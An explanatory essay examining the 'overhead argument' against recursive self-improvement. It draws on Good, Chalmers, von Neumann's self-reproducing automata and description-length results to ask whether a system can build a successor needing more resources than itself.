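# Can a system build a successor that needs more resources than the system itself?

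## What is being asked, and which resources count?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved system helps to make the next improvement. Most writing on it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where a program helps to write or train a better program, which then helps with the next one. In the classic statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again. He had sketched the idea in a 1959 IBM research lecture, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces on his website.

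In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates Good's paragraph as an argument about a numbered sequence of systems. AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its human or artificial creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. Each AIₙ then creates an AIₙ₊₁ more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something gets in the way, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

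Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have openly said they intend to use their models to develop the next ones. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, uses the term very broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system.

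### The overhead argument

An objector can grant everything Good assumed about intelligence and still doubt the chain. Building a machine takes tools, computing power, energy and material, and a better machine may take more of these than the existing one has. Let a successor be a system that an earlier system designs or builds and that should be more capable than its maker. The overhead argument is then short:

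1. Building the successor takes an amount B of some resource.
2. B is more than the system has.
3. The system can use only what it has.
4. Therefore the system cannot build the successor.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Whether the premises are true depends a good deal on what "building", "takes" and "has" mean.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes close to this argument in several places. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The least complexity that a system needs in order to improve itself may be more than that system can understand, much as a squirrel cannot work out how its own brain works. He adds that a system needs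 all of its memory to hold a model of itself, which leaves none for recording what the model does. He also suggests a much broader version, in which intelligence is itself a resource and a machine that produced more of it than it had would be like a perpetual motion machine. That version requires intelligence to obey something like a conservation law. The limiting resource differs between these versions, so B is undefined until someone specifies which resource it measures.

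Some well-known doubts about self-improvement are inductions from past failures. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", a label that AI researchers gave to the hope of an unboundedly self-improving machine after decades of learning programs that got better for a while and then stopped improving. Those failures don't explain why the next program should fail, whereas the overhead argument offers a shortage of resources as the reason.

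### Describing, building, testing and running

Premise 1 covers only building, but at least four steps require resources. The maker has to describe the successor, which means producing a design or program complete enough to work from. It has to build the successor by assembling hardware or, for most present-day AI, by training, the computation that produces a finished model. It has to test the result, because an unchecked change may not be an improvement. Finally, the successor has to run on hardware with enough memory and power for as long as anyone wants to use it.

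These requirements can differ greatly in size. For example, an architect's office has room for the plans of a tower but not for the tower. Good's argument, read strictly, is only about designing a successor, because he uses the verb "design" and leaves open who supplies the parts.

The work needed to build a successor can also shift from one category to another. Hall recounts a 1950 calculation by Alan Turing, who produced about a thousand digits of program a day and reckoned that sixty people working at his pace might write out an adult mind in fifty years. That is 3,000 years of labour, all spent on description. Turing preferred to program a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism", and then educate it. Hall estimates that the education would take a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, or less than 1% of the labour of direct programming. Most of the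 work would then go into raising the mind rather than writing it. Hall thinks Turing was too optimistic about how simple a child's mind is, but that affects how much labour is saved more than whether the work can shift.

The resources needed to build a successor include those needed to test it, which are easy to overlook. To prove that a successor is an improvement, a system would have to measure intelligence above its own level, which Yampolskiy lists as an unsolved problem. It also needs a standard for what counts as better. Without one, if one candidate plays better chess and another plays better poker, more computing time will not settle which of them is the improvement.

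In his 2007 paper, Hall estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and he noted that these multimillion-dollar machines already had other work to do. On that estimate, which now looks dated, even someone who had the finished program would have had almost nowhere to run it.

A shortage under any one heading is enough for premise 2 if the system must meet that requirement itself. But we can infer little about one heading from a figure for another. If a successor needs ten times its maker's memory to run, the maker does not necessarily need that much memory to describe it.

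### All at once, or over time

Suppose a system has 10 units of machinery and a job that takes 2,000 unit-days. It finishes in 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days. With 5 units it would need 400 days, and with one unit 2,000 days, but it would still finish. The 2,000 unit-days are a total requirement, meaning an amount of a resource that the maker uses over the whole construction.

Now suppose that one operation in the job needs 50 units working together, just as lifting a heavy load needs a strong enough crane. This is a peak requirement: the full amount must be available at once, and working for more days can't make up for a shortfall. A system with 10 units can never perform the operation unless it gets the use of 40 more.

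Hall offers an analogy for the first situation. A young animal eats in nibbles and a grown one in gulps, but given time, the young one could have eaten all the same food. He uses this to support the idea that a mind made of software might grow by writing more software for itself. The analogy works well for the total resources a successor needs, but it doesn't apply to resources that must be available all at once.

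In symbols, a system with R units and T days can meet a total requirement W if R × T ≥ W, and it can meet a peak requirement P only if R ≥ P. A deadline or a limited lifetime can restrict T. If the 2,000 unit-days must be completed within 100 days, the system needs 20 units, but it has only 10. If its machinery wears out after 150 days and it can neither repair nor replace it, it can deliver only 1,500 unit-days. When T is limited, a total requirement therefore acts like a peak requirement of W/T units. Turing's 3,000 years of programming is a total requirement that no single programmer could live long enough to meet.

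A system that can store a resource can later use it faster than it collects it. A solar panel that yields 1 kilowatt cannot run a 50-kilowatt furnace directly, but it supplies 1,000 kilowatt-hours in 1,000 hours of sunshine. With a large enough battery to store that energy, it can run the furnace for a while. So whether a small system has enough of a resource for a large job depends partly on whether it can save that resource up.

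### Where the system ends

In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that no human brain on its own has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself, though billions have had the opportunity. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* also quotes him as saying that recursive improvement is already happening at the level of civilisation, at a roughly linear pace. These claims are compatible because the first concerns a single brain, while the second concerns many brains building on recorded knowledge over a few thousand years. Hall relies on the same difference when he argues that an individual's memory and lifespan limit what that person can learn, while the scientific community as a whole has no evident upper bound.

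The overhead argument depends on this choice. In an invented example, a program runs on one computer, which is owned by a company that is part of an economy. Building the program's successor takes 5,000 processors at once.

| Where the boundary runs | Processors inside it | Processors needed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The program's share of the computer | 1 | 4,999 |
| The computer | 8 | 4,992 |
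| The company | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| The economy | 10,000,000 | none |

Widening the boundary of the system makes premise 2 harder to defend and premise 3 easier. Premise 2, that the successor takes more than the system has, is true of the program, the computer and the company, but false of the economy. Premise 3, that the system can use only what it has, is close to a truism for a whole economy, which has nobody to borrow from. It is doubtful for a program, since programs routinely use machines that are not part of them.

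The support environment is everything outside the boundary that goes into the successor: tools, computers, materials, energy, data and people. The boundary has to be the same for the maker and the successor. If we count everything the economy puts into the successor but only what is on the maker's own disk, Premise 2 comes out true whatever the facts are.

Yampolskiy considers a system that has filled its memory with a model of itself and starts writing to an external disk. He counts the disk as part of the system, so the model has to include the disk as well, and so on without end. Under that rule, a system can use only what it has, because anything it uses becomes part of it. Elsewhere in the same paper, he leaves open whether an isolated system could improve itself or would need the internet, people or other AI systems.

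He also defines self-improvement strictly. Almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but in his view a system that just buys more of the same hardware has not become better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Ord's more inclusive usage has no such rule. Two people could therefore agree that a program rented a thousand extra processors and trained its replacement, yet disagree about whether this was self-improvement. The overhead argument concerns only whether the replacement gets made.

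Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from exercising a capacity it has, such as a war or a decision to stop. He addresses the boundary question in a footnote, remarking that a lack of resources could count as a defeater or could mean that the system never had the capacity. He adds that the distinction will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for the overhead argument. If a shortage is a defeater, a maker without enough machinery still has the capacity to build its successor but can't exercise it until it gets more machinery. If the shortage is a lack of capacity, Chalmers's chain breaks at that step.

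### One successor, or a long line of them

People who raise the problem of overhead may mean either of two claims. The one-step claim is that a system cannot build even its next successor. The growth claim is that a system may be able to build its next successor, and perhaps several more can follow, but the resources needed to build each successor grow faster from one generation to the next than the resources available.

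Computer chips are the usual example of the growth version. Ord recounts a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Their first doubling of speed takes two years. Because these AI researchers are programs, they now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. After four years the speed is infinite. Ord lists several reasons why this will not happen. One is that Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in computing, has continued only with ever more labour and capital, so each new generation of chips has been harder to pay for.

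Both versions are failures of one condition. Let Rₙ be the resources that generation n can command, whether it owns them or can obtain them, and let Bₙ₊₁ be the cost of building generation n+1. The chain continues as long as, in every generation,

Rₙ ≥ Bₙ₊₁

The one-step version is the claim that R₀ < B₁. The growth version is the claim that the inequality holds at first and fails at some later n. Extra energy doesn't help a maker that has run out of memory, so when several resources are involved, the condition applies to each separately unless one can substitute for another.

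In an example of the growth version, the first system controls 100 machines, and building its successor takes 50 machines at once. Each successor controls one and a half times as many machines as the system that built it, and takes twice as many to build as the previous successor.

| Generation doing the building | Machines it commands | Machines the next generation takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
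| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 |
| 3 | about 338 | 400 |

The chain ends with the third successor. If the two growth rates are swapped, it never runs short of resources. But growth rates don't matter if the first successor takes 120 machines and the first system has only 100, because then there are no later generations.

The table treats the cost as a peak requirement. If the costs are instead totals, in machine-years of work, the first successor takes 50 ÷ 100, or half a year. Each later one takes a third longer than its predecessor, so the fourth needs about 14 months and the eleventh nearly nine years. The chain slows down but continues unless the makers wear out or someone abandons the work.

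A chain can also satisfy the condition and still produce little improvement. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that keep halving never compound to more than about 21%, even if there are enough resources to build every generation. This objection is about diminishing returns, so it would apply even if resources were unlimited.

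The condition also doesn't have to hold forever. Chalmers notes that his argument needs only a limited number of generations, such as a hundred, as long as that many steps of size δ add up to superintelligence. Anyone who relies on the growth version therefore needs to estimate at which generation building a successor will take more resources than the system has, and how capable the systems will be by then.

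## Must a machine be more complicated than anything it builds?

The mathematician John von Neumann stated the overhead argument in terms of complexity in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948. Automata are machines that follow fixed rules, and he discussed living things as automata too. Von Neumann reasoned that if one automaton can build another, the parent must in some way contain a complete description of the product, along with mechanisms that interpret the description and carry out the work. The parent then has everything that went into the product plus some additional machinery, so we would expect complexity to fall with each generation.

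Suppose we could measure complexity, and that a machine's interpreting and building machinery always accounted for at least 5 units. A parent of 100 units could then build a product of at most 95, and that product could build one of at most 90. The line would die out within twenty generations, even with more energy or material.

Von Neumann (1966) gave the argument some everyday support in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* by noting that a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces people make with it. The book includes lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited them from a poor transcript after von Neumann's death, so the wording is partly Burks's.

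Von Neumann thought the argument plausible but plainly contradicted by nature. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and through evolution their descendants have become more complex. In the Illinois lectures he considered a way to rescue the argument. A gene acts inside an organism of the same kind, so perhaps it needs to provide only a few cues and the organism supplies the rest. That might explain how a human being comes from something as small as a set of genes. He didn't think it could explain evolution, which started from simple entities in lifeless surroundings. He found it inconceivable that those entities contained any description of the organisms that descended from them.

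This evidence shows that the conclusion is false for long lines of descent, but it doesn't show which step of the argument fails. Von Neumann didn't expect biology to identify the faulty step, because too little was known about how organisms work. He turned instead to machines he could specify completely.

### Building from loose parts

Von Neumann took his method from Alan Turing, who had studied an imaginary computing machine with a finite number of internal states and a long paper tape. Turing proved that one "universal" machine can imitate any other, even one twice its size, if its tape carries a description of the other machine. Von Neumann thought this no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions. But Turing's machines only write marks on tape, and von Neumann needed machines that build other machines.

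For that, von Neumann needed a list of elementary parts, and he thought about a dozen kinds would do. Burks reconstructed an early list of eight from notes and memories of three talks that von Neumann gave in June 1948. Four of the parts handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine floats in a reservoir containing large numbers of all these parts. It catches the ones that bump into it and identifies them by testing them. For example, a girder passes no signal, and a muscle contracts when stimulated.

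The value of the result depends on the choice of parts. Von Neumann warned that parts as elaborate as whole organisms already do what the theory should explain. Someone who starts from single atoms gets lost in physics and chemistry before reaching any question about organisation. Von Neumann admitted that only common sense can settle how complex the parts should be.

### The self-reproducing machine

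The construction in the 1948 lecture has five steps:

1. Design a constructor, A. Given an instruction I that describes any machine, A collects parts from the reservoir and builds that machine. The instruction is a chain of parts that works like a marked tape.
2. Design a copier, B, which makes a duplicate of any instruction.
3. Design a control mechanism, C. It makes A build the machine that I describes, makes B copy I, inserts the copy into the new machine, and then releases the new machine into the reservoir.
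4. Call the combination of A, B and C by a single name, D.
5. Write the instruction that describes D, which we can call I(D), and insert it into D. Call the result E.

When E runs, A reads I(D) and builds a second D. B then copies I(D), and C inserts the copy into the second D. The new machine consists of D and I(D), so it is another E.

The instruction I(D) describes only D, and the machine uses it in two ways. A follows it as a series of commands, while B copies it mark by mark without interpreting it, much as a photocopier copies a page in any language. Because B copies the instruction directly, the machine doesn't need a description of the instruction, which would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

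The definition isn't circular either, because von Neumann could specify A, B and C for any instruction before he had a particular one in mind. D therefore exists before anyone writes I(D), and adding I(D) doesn't alter D. The same approach avoids a problem Yampolskiy raises, in which a system that stores a full model of itself must also model the storage. A system that only has to reproduce its storage can copy the contents instead of modelling them.

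The opening argument fails because it assumes that the parent must contain a complete description of the product. E contains a complete description of only part of its product, the machinery D. It makes the other part by copying that description, so complexity doesn't have to decrease from one generation to the next.

In the version von Neumann gave at Illinois, A uses up the instruction as it builds. Burks worked out that if B makes two copies, A consumes one and the other goes to the offspring, leaving the parent intact but without an instruction. For both machines to reproduce again, B has to make three copies.

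### Building something larger

A machine that only makes perfect copies of itself does not produce a better successor. Von Neumann next replaced the instruction I(D) with I(D + F), which describes both D and another machine F. The parent then builds F as well as a copy of itself. F can be any machine that can be built from the elementary parts, including one much larger than D.

As an invented example, suppose D has 1,000 parts and the instruction needs 10 parts of tape for every part it describes.

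| Parts in F | Parts in D | Parts in the instruction | Whole parent | Parts taken from the reservoir for one copy and one F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 | 33,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 510,000 | 511,000 | 561,000 |

In the last row, the machinery builds something fifty times its own size without any change to its design. If "the maker" means D, the claim that a maker must be larger than its product is false. But the whole parent, including the instruction, is about ten times larger than F. Von Neumann told his audience not to worry about how a fixed constructor can build things larger than itself, because a larger product has an instruction of "presumably still greater size". So a larger product requires a larger instruction and more from the reservoir, but not larger machinery.

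The instruction can sometimes be smaller than the product. Suppose F is a row of 50,000 identical girders, and A can obey a command to repeat a step. Then 100 parts of tape might be enough to describe F, and the whole parent would have 11,100 parts, less than a quarter as many as F. At Illinois, von Neumann suggested that the tape should list the steps of the work rather than the pieces of the finished machine, which allows shortcuts of this kind. How much they can shorten the tape depends on the product's description length, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is very small for a row of identical girders.

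The instructions for building some products may be no simpler than the products themselves, so whoever wrote them would have to work out every detail. Earlier in the 1948 lecture, von Neumann discussed the brain's ability to recognise similar shapes, and suggested that the simplest full description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain.

The physicist Freeman Dyson saw the fixed machinery as the important part of the result. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his view that evolution doesn't have to redesign an organism's basic biochemistry to produce a more complex one. It only has to modify and extend the genetic instructions. <br>

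### What the proof takes for granted

The most obvious assumption is the reservoir, which supplies ready-made parts practically without limit, so the parent never has to mine, refine or manufacture anything. Premise 3 of the overhead argument is therefore false by stipulation for material, since the machine may use a support environment that it doesn't own. Anyone who applies the result to a real system has to ask what fills the reservoir, because a machine that assembles robots from delivered motors and chips relies on far more outside manufacturing than one that starts with ore.

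The model leaves out energy. According to Burks, von Neumann meant to ignore fuel in his first design and perhaps add a battery later as another elementary part. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the machine cannot maintain itself, so outside damage could easily stop it. When the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked after the lecture about machines that replace their own damaged parts, von Neumann replied that one can certainly design them under suitable conditions. He blamed the difficulty on materials that don't heal as living tissue does, and saw no obstacle in principle.

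The proof also sets no time limit, so the parent in the last row of the table can take as long as it needs to catch 561,000 parts one after another. Most of what a large product needs is therefore a total requirement. But the instruction is a peak requirement for storage if the parent must carry all of it from the start.

Von Neumann also did not explain where the first such machine comes from. He called the existence of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude", and self-reproduction makes that less puzzling only once one of them exists. The overhead argument is about what an existing system can build, so this gap does not support it.

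Von Neumann's lecture outlines the argument rather than proving it in full, and asserts at several points that a component presents no difficulty of principle. He later began a detailed design in a different setting, a grid of square cells that change state according to their neighbours, but left the manuscript unfinished, and Burks completed the design. *From Idea to Reality* puts the machine and its tape at roughly 200,000 cells, and dates the first working implementation, with some simplifications, to 1995. This work establishes the logic of self-reproduction, but neither the outline nor the grid design gives an example of a machine that works out a better design than its own.

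### The critical size

Von Neumann still thought the overhead argument was partly right. He concluded that it holds for machines below a certain level of complexity, which can build only things less complicated than themselves. Above that level, he said at Illinois, construction can become "explosive" if arranged properly, with each machine building others more complex and more capable than itself.

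Von Neumann guessed that with one or two dozen simple kinds of part, the critical size would be in the millions of parts. He had no good estimate, and he said the number depends on how one defines the parts. The 200,000 cells of his later design neither confirm nor refute the guess, because a cell that can take any of 29 states is a different kind of unit from a girder or a muscle.

The evidence is stronger for one half of this claim than for the other. One working self-reproducing machine shows that construction without loss is possible at that machine's size. Showing that it is impossible at smaller sizes would require ruling out every smaller machine, and von Neumann offered only the example of machine tools and the remark that complication at lower levels is "probably" degenerative. Some simple things, such as growing crystals, do copy themselves in a sense, but von Neumann excluded crystals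 by requiring that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on random changes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists logical universality, the ability to act as a general-purpose computer, among the features he considered sufficient for replication without loss of complexity. A sufficient feature may not be necessary, so the critical size is best read as an upper limit on how large a machine has to be.

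A more basic difficulty is that von Neumann never defined "complication". In 1948 he said that nobody had clearly formulated the concept. In 1949 he described it as the potential to do things, and judged an object by how involved its purposeful operations are rather than by how involved the object is. He said we don't know how to measure it, and used the number of parts as the crudest possible standard. He expected a proper definition to come only after people had studied critical examples, as had happened in physics with energy and entropy.

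Whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself depends on how we measure complication. If we count the parts in the machinery, D can build things far more complicated than itself. If we measure the information in the whole parent, F adds nothing new, because the parent's tape already held F's full description. Von Neumann accepted this when he said that on any reasonable view a description is as complex as the thing it describes. If complication means what a machine can do, the construction shows only that F may be able to do things that D can't. This last meaning is the one that matters for a successor and the closest to what von Neumann meant by the word, but he had no measure for it.

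### Does self-copying use up too much of the machine?

A machine that carries a copier and a description of itself has less room for everything else. Blee-Goldman (2025) argued in *You Gotta Be Dumb to Live Forever* that this loss is enormous. The essay compares programs by Σ(n), the most output that any n-bit program can produce before it halts. A self-copying program that spends k of its n bits on copying has n − k bits left for other work, so its best output is Σ(n − k). Because Σ grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate, the ratio Σ(n − k) ÷ Σ(n) is as close to zero as one likes at some lengths.

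The mathematics is sound, but it supports much less than Blee-Goldman's claim that the trade-off between persistence and computing power is "absolute". The ratio becomes tiny at certain lengths, but not necessarily at all of them. A self-copying program can also recover the whole loss by growing k bits longer. If copying takes 1,000 bits, a self-copying program of 1,001,000 bits has as much room for other work as an ordinary program of 1,000,000 bits. The overhead is 0.1%, and the percentage falls as the program grows.

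Blee-Goldman acknowledges in a later essay, *We Die Because it's a Computational Necessity*, that the first one contained many errors. In the new version, the program has limited memory and time. If time runs out before the program has used all the states its memory allows, self-copying doesn't reduce what it achieves. With enough time to use them all, a self-copying program achieves only 1/2ᵏ as much as an ordinary one of the same size, because every bit of memory doubles the number of available states. Here too, k more bits make up the difference.

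The later essay also argues that some jobs destroy the worker's own blueprint, a problem that more memory doesn't solve. Certain immune cells, for example, cut out and discard stretches of their own DNA to make antibodies, so they can't pass those stretches on. Blee-Goldman's solution is a protected replicator that builds separate, expendable workers. Von Neumann had already described this arrangement, with F as the worker.

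All this treats k as fixed, which is doubtful if errors occur, because a longer instruction gives the copier more chances to make a mistake. After the 1948 lecture, von Neumann worked through an example that shows how much extra machinery protection might require. A machine that errs once in 10¹⁰ operations will make about 100 errors in a job of 10¹² operations, which makes it useless if every step matters. If three such machines do the job side by side, compare results after each operation and go with the majority, the job fails only if two of them err on the same operation. The chance of that happening anywhere in the job is 10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 33 million, assuming that the machines fail independently and the comparison itself is faultless. On those assumptions, tripling the machinery makes the job almost certain to succeed, so reliable copying takes more machinery, but the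 amount needn't grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

### Where a longer instruction comes from

None of the components described so far can create a new design. A follows the instruction, B copies it, and C switches A and B on in turn. For the next machine to be better than the last, something has to change what is on the tape.

Random change to the tape is one source. A change in the part that describes D usually produces sterile offspring, because the constructor, copier or control no longer works. A change in the part that describes F leaves reproduction intact, and every later generation builds the altered F. In the earlier example with an F of 2,000 parts, two-thirds of the tape describes F, so about two-thirds of random changes would be survivable. With an F of 50,000 parts, the share is 98%.

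However, a survivable change is rarely an improvement, and von Neumann did not estimate how often it would be. At Illinois he defined a mutation as a random change to one element. Such a change can alter an instruction, but the instruction can keep getting longer only if copying errors add new stretches of tape.

Selection can find the rare improvements, but it takes material and time. Suppose one altered F in a million is better than the original. With the F of 2,000 parts, each trial takes 33,000 parts from the reservoir, so a million trials take 33 billion. If every machine copies itself once per round, a single parent has more than a million descendants after twenty rounds. The population could dismantle its failures and reuse the parts, which would reduce the stock it needs at any one time. In this way a simple machine's descendants can acquire a design that it never contained, using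 parts from their surroundings.

Whether such a search produces greater complexity depends on what is copying itself. *From Idea to Reality* describes the experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli, who started on graph paper and moved in 1953 to the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. In his first system, whole numbers on a strip of squares copied themselves into other squares and sometimes mutated. They adapted to their conditions, but Barricelli saw that reproduction and mutation alone would never turn them into anything more complex than plain numbers. He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Cooperating groups appeared, and some of them could repair damage or live as parasites on others. By 1960 he had groups playing a simple board game for the right to occupy a square, and their play improved in several runs,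 though not consistently. These later successes still started from numbers that Barricelli had made able to copy themselves.

The other source is design. An engineer can write I(D + F) and hand it to the machine, so that the engineer and the machine together make F. Alternatively, F could be a computer that works out new instructions and passes them to A. Von Neumann's scheme allows this, since F can be any machine, but it doesn't specify how large such a designer would have to be. By 1952 McCulloch was describing the proposal in similar terms. He added that a machine of this kind could learn, and could therefore make other machines better adapted to their environment than itself. What it learns comes from outside, as the girders do. A machine cut off from its surroundings would have to compute the better design from what is already on its tape.

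## Can a program write another that it lacks the resources to run?

Von Neumann had no measure of complication, but in the 1960s mathematicians found an exact measure of how much information an object contains. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990), a chapter in a handbook of theoretical computer science, defines this measure, the description length K(x) of an object x, as the number of bits in the smallest program that starts with a blank memory, outputs x and then stops.

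A very short program can print a million ones, because it needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits, and a command to print that many ones. Printing the results of a million fair coin tosses almost always takes a program of about a million bits, because the results have no pattern that a shorter program could use. Changing the programming language changes K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

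### What a closed program can write

With this measure, one version of the overhead argument can be proved. Suppose a program p takes no input and writes another program, q.

1. Take the shortest program that outputs p. Its length is K(p).
2. Put a fixed instruction in front of it: run the program that follows, then run whatever it outputs.
3. The combined program outputs q, and its length is K(p) + c, where c is the length of the fixed instruction.
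4. The shortest program that outputs q can't be longer than this one, so K(q) ≤ K(p) + c.

The constant c is the same for every p and q. If p reads an input x, the combined program must also contain x, which raises the limit to K(p) + K(x) + c.

People often state the theorem without the constant, which makes it false. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a message to a mailing list about AI, lists arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One argument against is that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is another name for description length. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. It is a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. The machine has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only a finite number of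 machines have a description as short as the first machine's, so some descendant must have a longer one. The parent of the first such descendant therefore built a machine with a longer description than its own. McCabe accepted the counterexample and pointed to the general theorem, which allows such an increase up to the constant.

### A million generations for about 20 bits

If every step can add c bits, a million steps might seem able to add a million times c. Matt Mahoney proved that they add far less. Let P₁ write P₂, let P₂ write P₃, and so on. To produce Pₙ, a program needs only P₁, the number n and an instruction to repeat the step until it reaches the nth program. So

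K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + lower-order terms

Writing down n takes about 10 bits for a thousand generations, 20 for a million and 40 for a trillion. The lower-order terms are a constant and the bits that mark where n ends. A standard method uses about 9 bits to mark the end when n is a million. The gain is small because P₁ already determines everything about the millionth program except its generation number.

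Yampolskiy reports the result and the definitions it uses. A goal gives each output a score, and a program has that goal if, as it gets more time, its score never falls and keeps rising. One program improves on another, roughly, if it scores higher under the same time limit. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it starts an endless sequence in which each program writes an improved successor.

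Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's result to mean that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. But Mahoney's sequence improves forever while its description grows only logarithmically, so the result can't show that improvement must stop. Mahoney had written a self-improving program of this kind, which he called "rather trivial". He conceded, in a message quoted in Denis's *Re: A model of RSI* (2008), that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that would give better output if it could run longer.

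The derivation requires that the programs be deterministic and receive no outside data after the start. If they toss coins, a description of Pₙ has to include the results, at one bit per toss. Mahoney made the second condition part of his definition of RSI, and he did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as examples. His result therefore doesn't cover a system that reads, experiments or trains on new data.

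McCabe thought the whole issue moot because the input to any real device is hugely complex. Mahoney's own estimates suggest how much outside data can matter. He put the genetic information behind the human brain at about 10⁷ bits and the amount a brain can learn at about 10⁹ bits. If those figures are right, genes can account for only about 1% of what is in a brain that has learned all it can.

### A short description can be expensive to run

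Description length doesn't measure running time or working memory. Suppose a short program writes out a network of a trillion numbers, using a simple rule that gives the number at each position. It can track its position with a 40-bit counter, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. It calculates one number, sends it to external storage, adds one to the counter and repeats. At a million numbers a second, it finishes in less than 12 days.

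If each number takes 2 bytes, the finished network takes 2 terabytes, and a computer has to hold the whole network in memory to run it at normal speed. The program that wrote it never held more than one of the numbers in memory at a time, though its support environment had to supply storage for the finished network.

A network filled in by an arbitrary rule would almost certainly be useless, so the example is only about size. A computer with little memory could also run this network slowly, by recalculating each number whenever it needed it. That works because the rule is quick to compute. If the numbers came from a year-long computation, the computer might have to repeat the year's work every time it needed one.

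A program can also have a long description but need little computation. A 2-terabyte table of coin tosses takes about 16 trillion bits to describe, but looking up one entry takes almost no work. Conversely, McCabe gives the example of a billion PCs, whose description length is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's. If the PCs are identical, the difference is little more than the 30 bits needed to write the number one billion.

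*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on this argument against self-improvement, describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner may be very intricate, but its description is no longer than the rules of the tournament plus the criterion for winning. The essay also notes that the Earth would have a much longer description than the whole universe. The laws of physics might be enough to generate the universe, but a description of the Earth also has to specify where in the universe to look.

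The description-length bound therefore limits only the writing of the successor's program, and only for a maker without outside information. Such a maker can't put much detail into its successor that its own program didn't already determine. The bound doesn't limit how much material the successor takes to build or how much memory it takes to run.

### Does a better program need a longer description?

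The bound would still rule out self-improvement if every better program had a longer description. A Twitter user, @atroyn, defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information. @atroyn argued that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity, so it needs a longer description. Since no program can output another with a longer description, @atroyn concluded that none can output a more intelligent one. *Contra Anton*, a forum post, quotes this argument and disputes it.

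*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argues that better prediction doesn't require a longer description. A program that reasons almost ideally can be short, because it applies one general rule for weighing hypotheses. A worse program may need a longer description, because the description must specify its particular errors.

One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred points on the path and draws straight lines between them. The second uses the equation of a parabola. If each point consists of a time and two coordinates, at 32 bits per number, the first program stores 9,600 bits of data. The second stores only a starting position, a velocity and the strength of gravity, which take up five numbers, or 160 bits. It also predicts the path more accurately.

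Other commenters partly defend @atroyn, suggesting that he may have meant the shortest program that reaches a given accuracy. If no program of the same length is more accurate, then greater accuracy does require a longer one. One of them also cites a theorem that a program must itself be complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. These points apply to a program that can't be improved without making it longer. As another commenter replies, the first AI that people write is unlikely to be such a program. Nobody in the discussion estimates how much real programs could improve without getting longer.

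A program that learns Go by playing against itself can improve greatly while its description barely changes. If a fixed rule generates its random choices, its description after a billion games differs from its description after one only in the number of games. Over those games, it may go from playing at random to playing very well.

*Complexity and Intelligence* finds a similar mistake in an argument from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this for all programs up to a size much greater than its own description length. This doesn't mean that a longer description would let it solve more cases, since adding random bits would lengthen the description without helping with mathematics.

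### Building only what one could simulate

Another commenter on *Contra Anton* restates the argument without using description length, saying that a machine can build only machines that it could simulate, so it gains nothing by building them. Mahoney's list includes a similar argument, that an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy turns the idea into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a system cannot solve a problem X, but it rewrites its code and the new version solves X. The rewriting could have been part of the original system's method for solving X, so the original could solve X, which contradicts the assumption.

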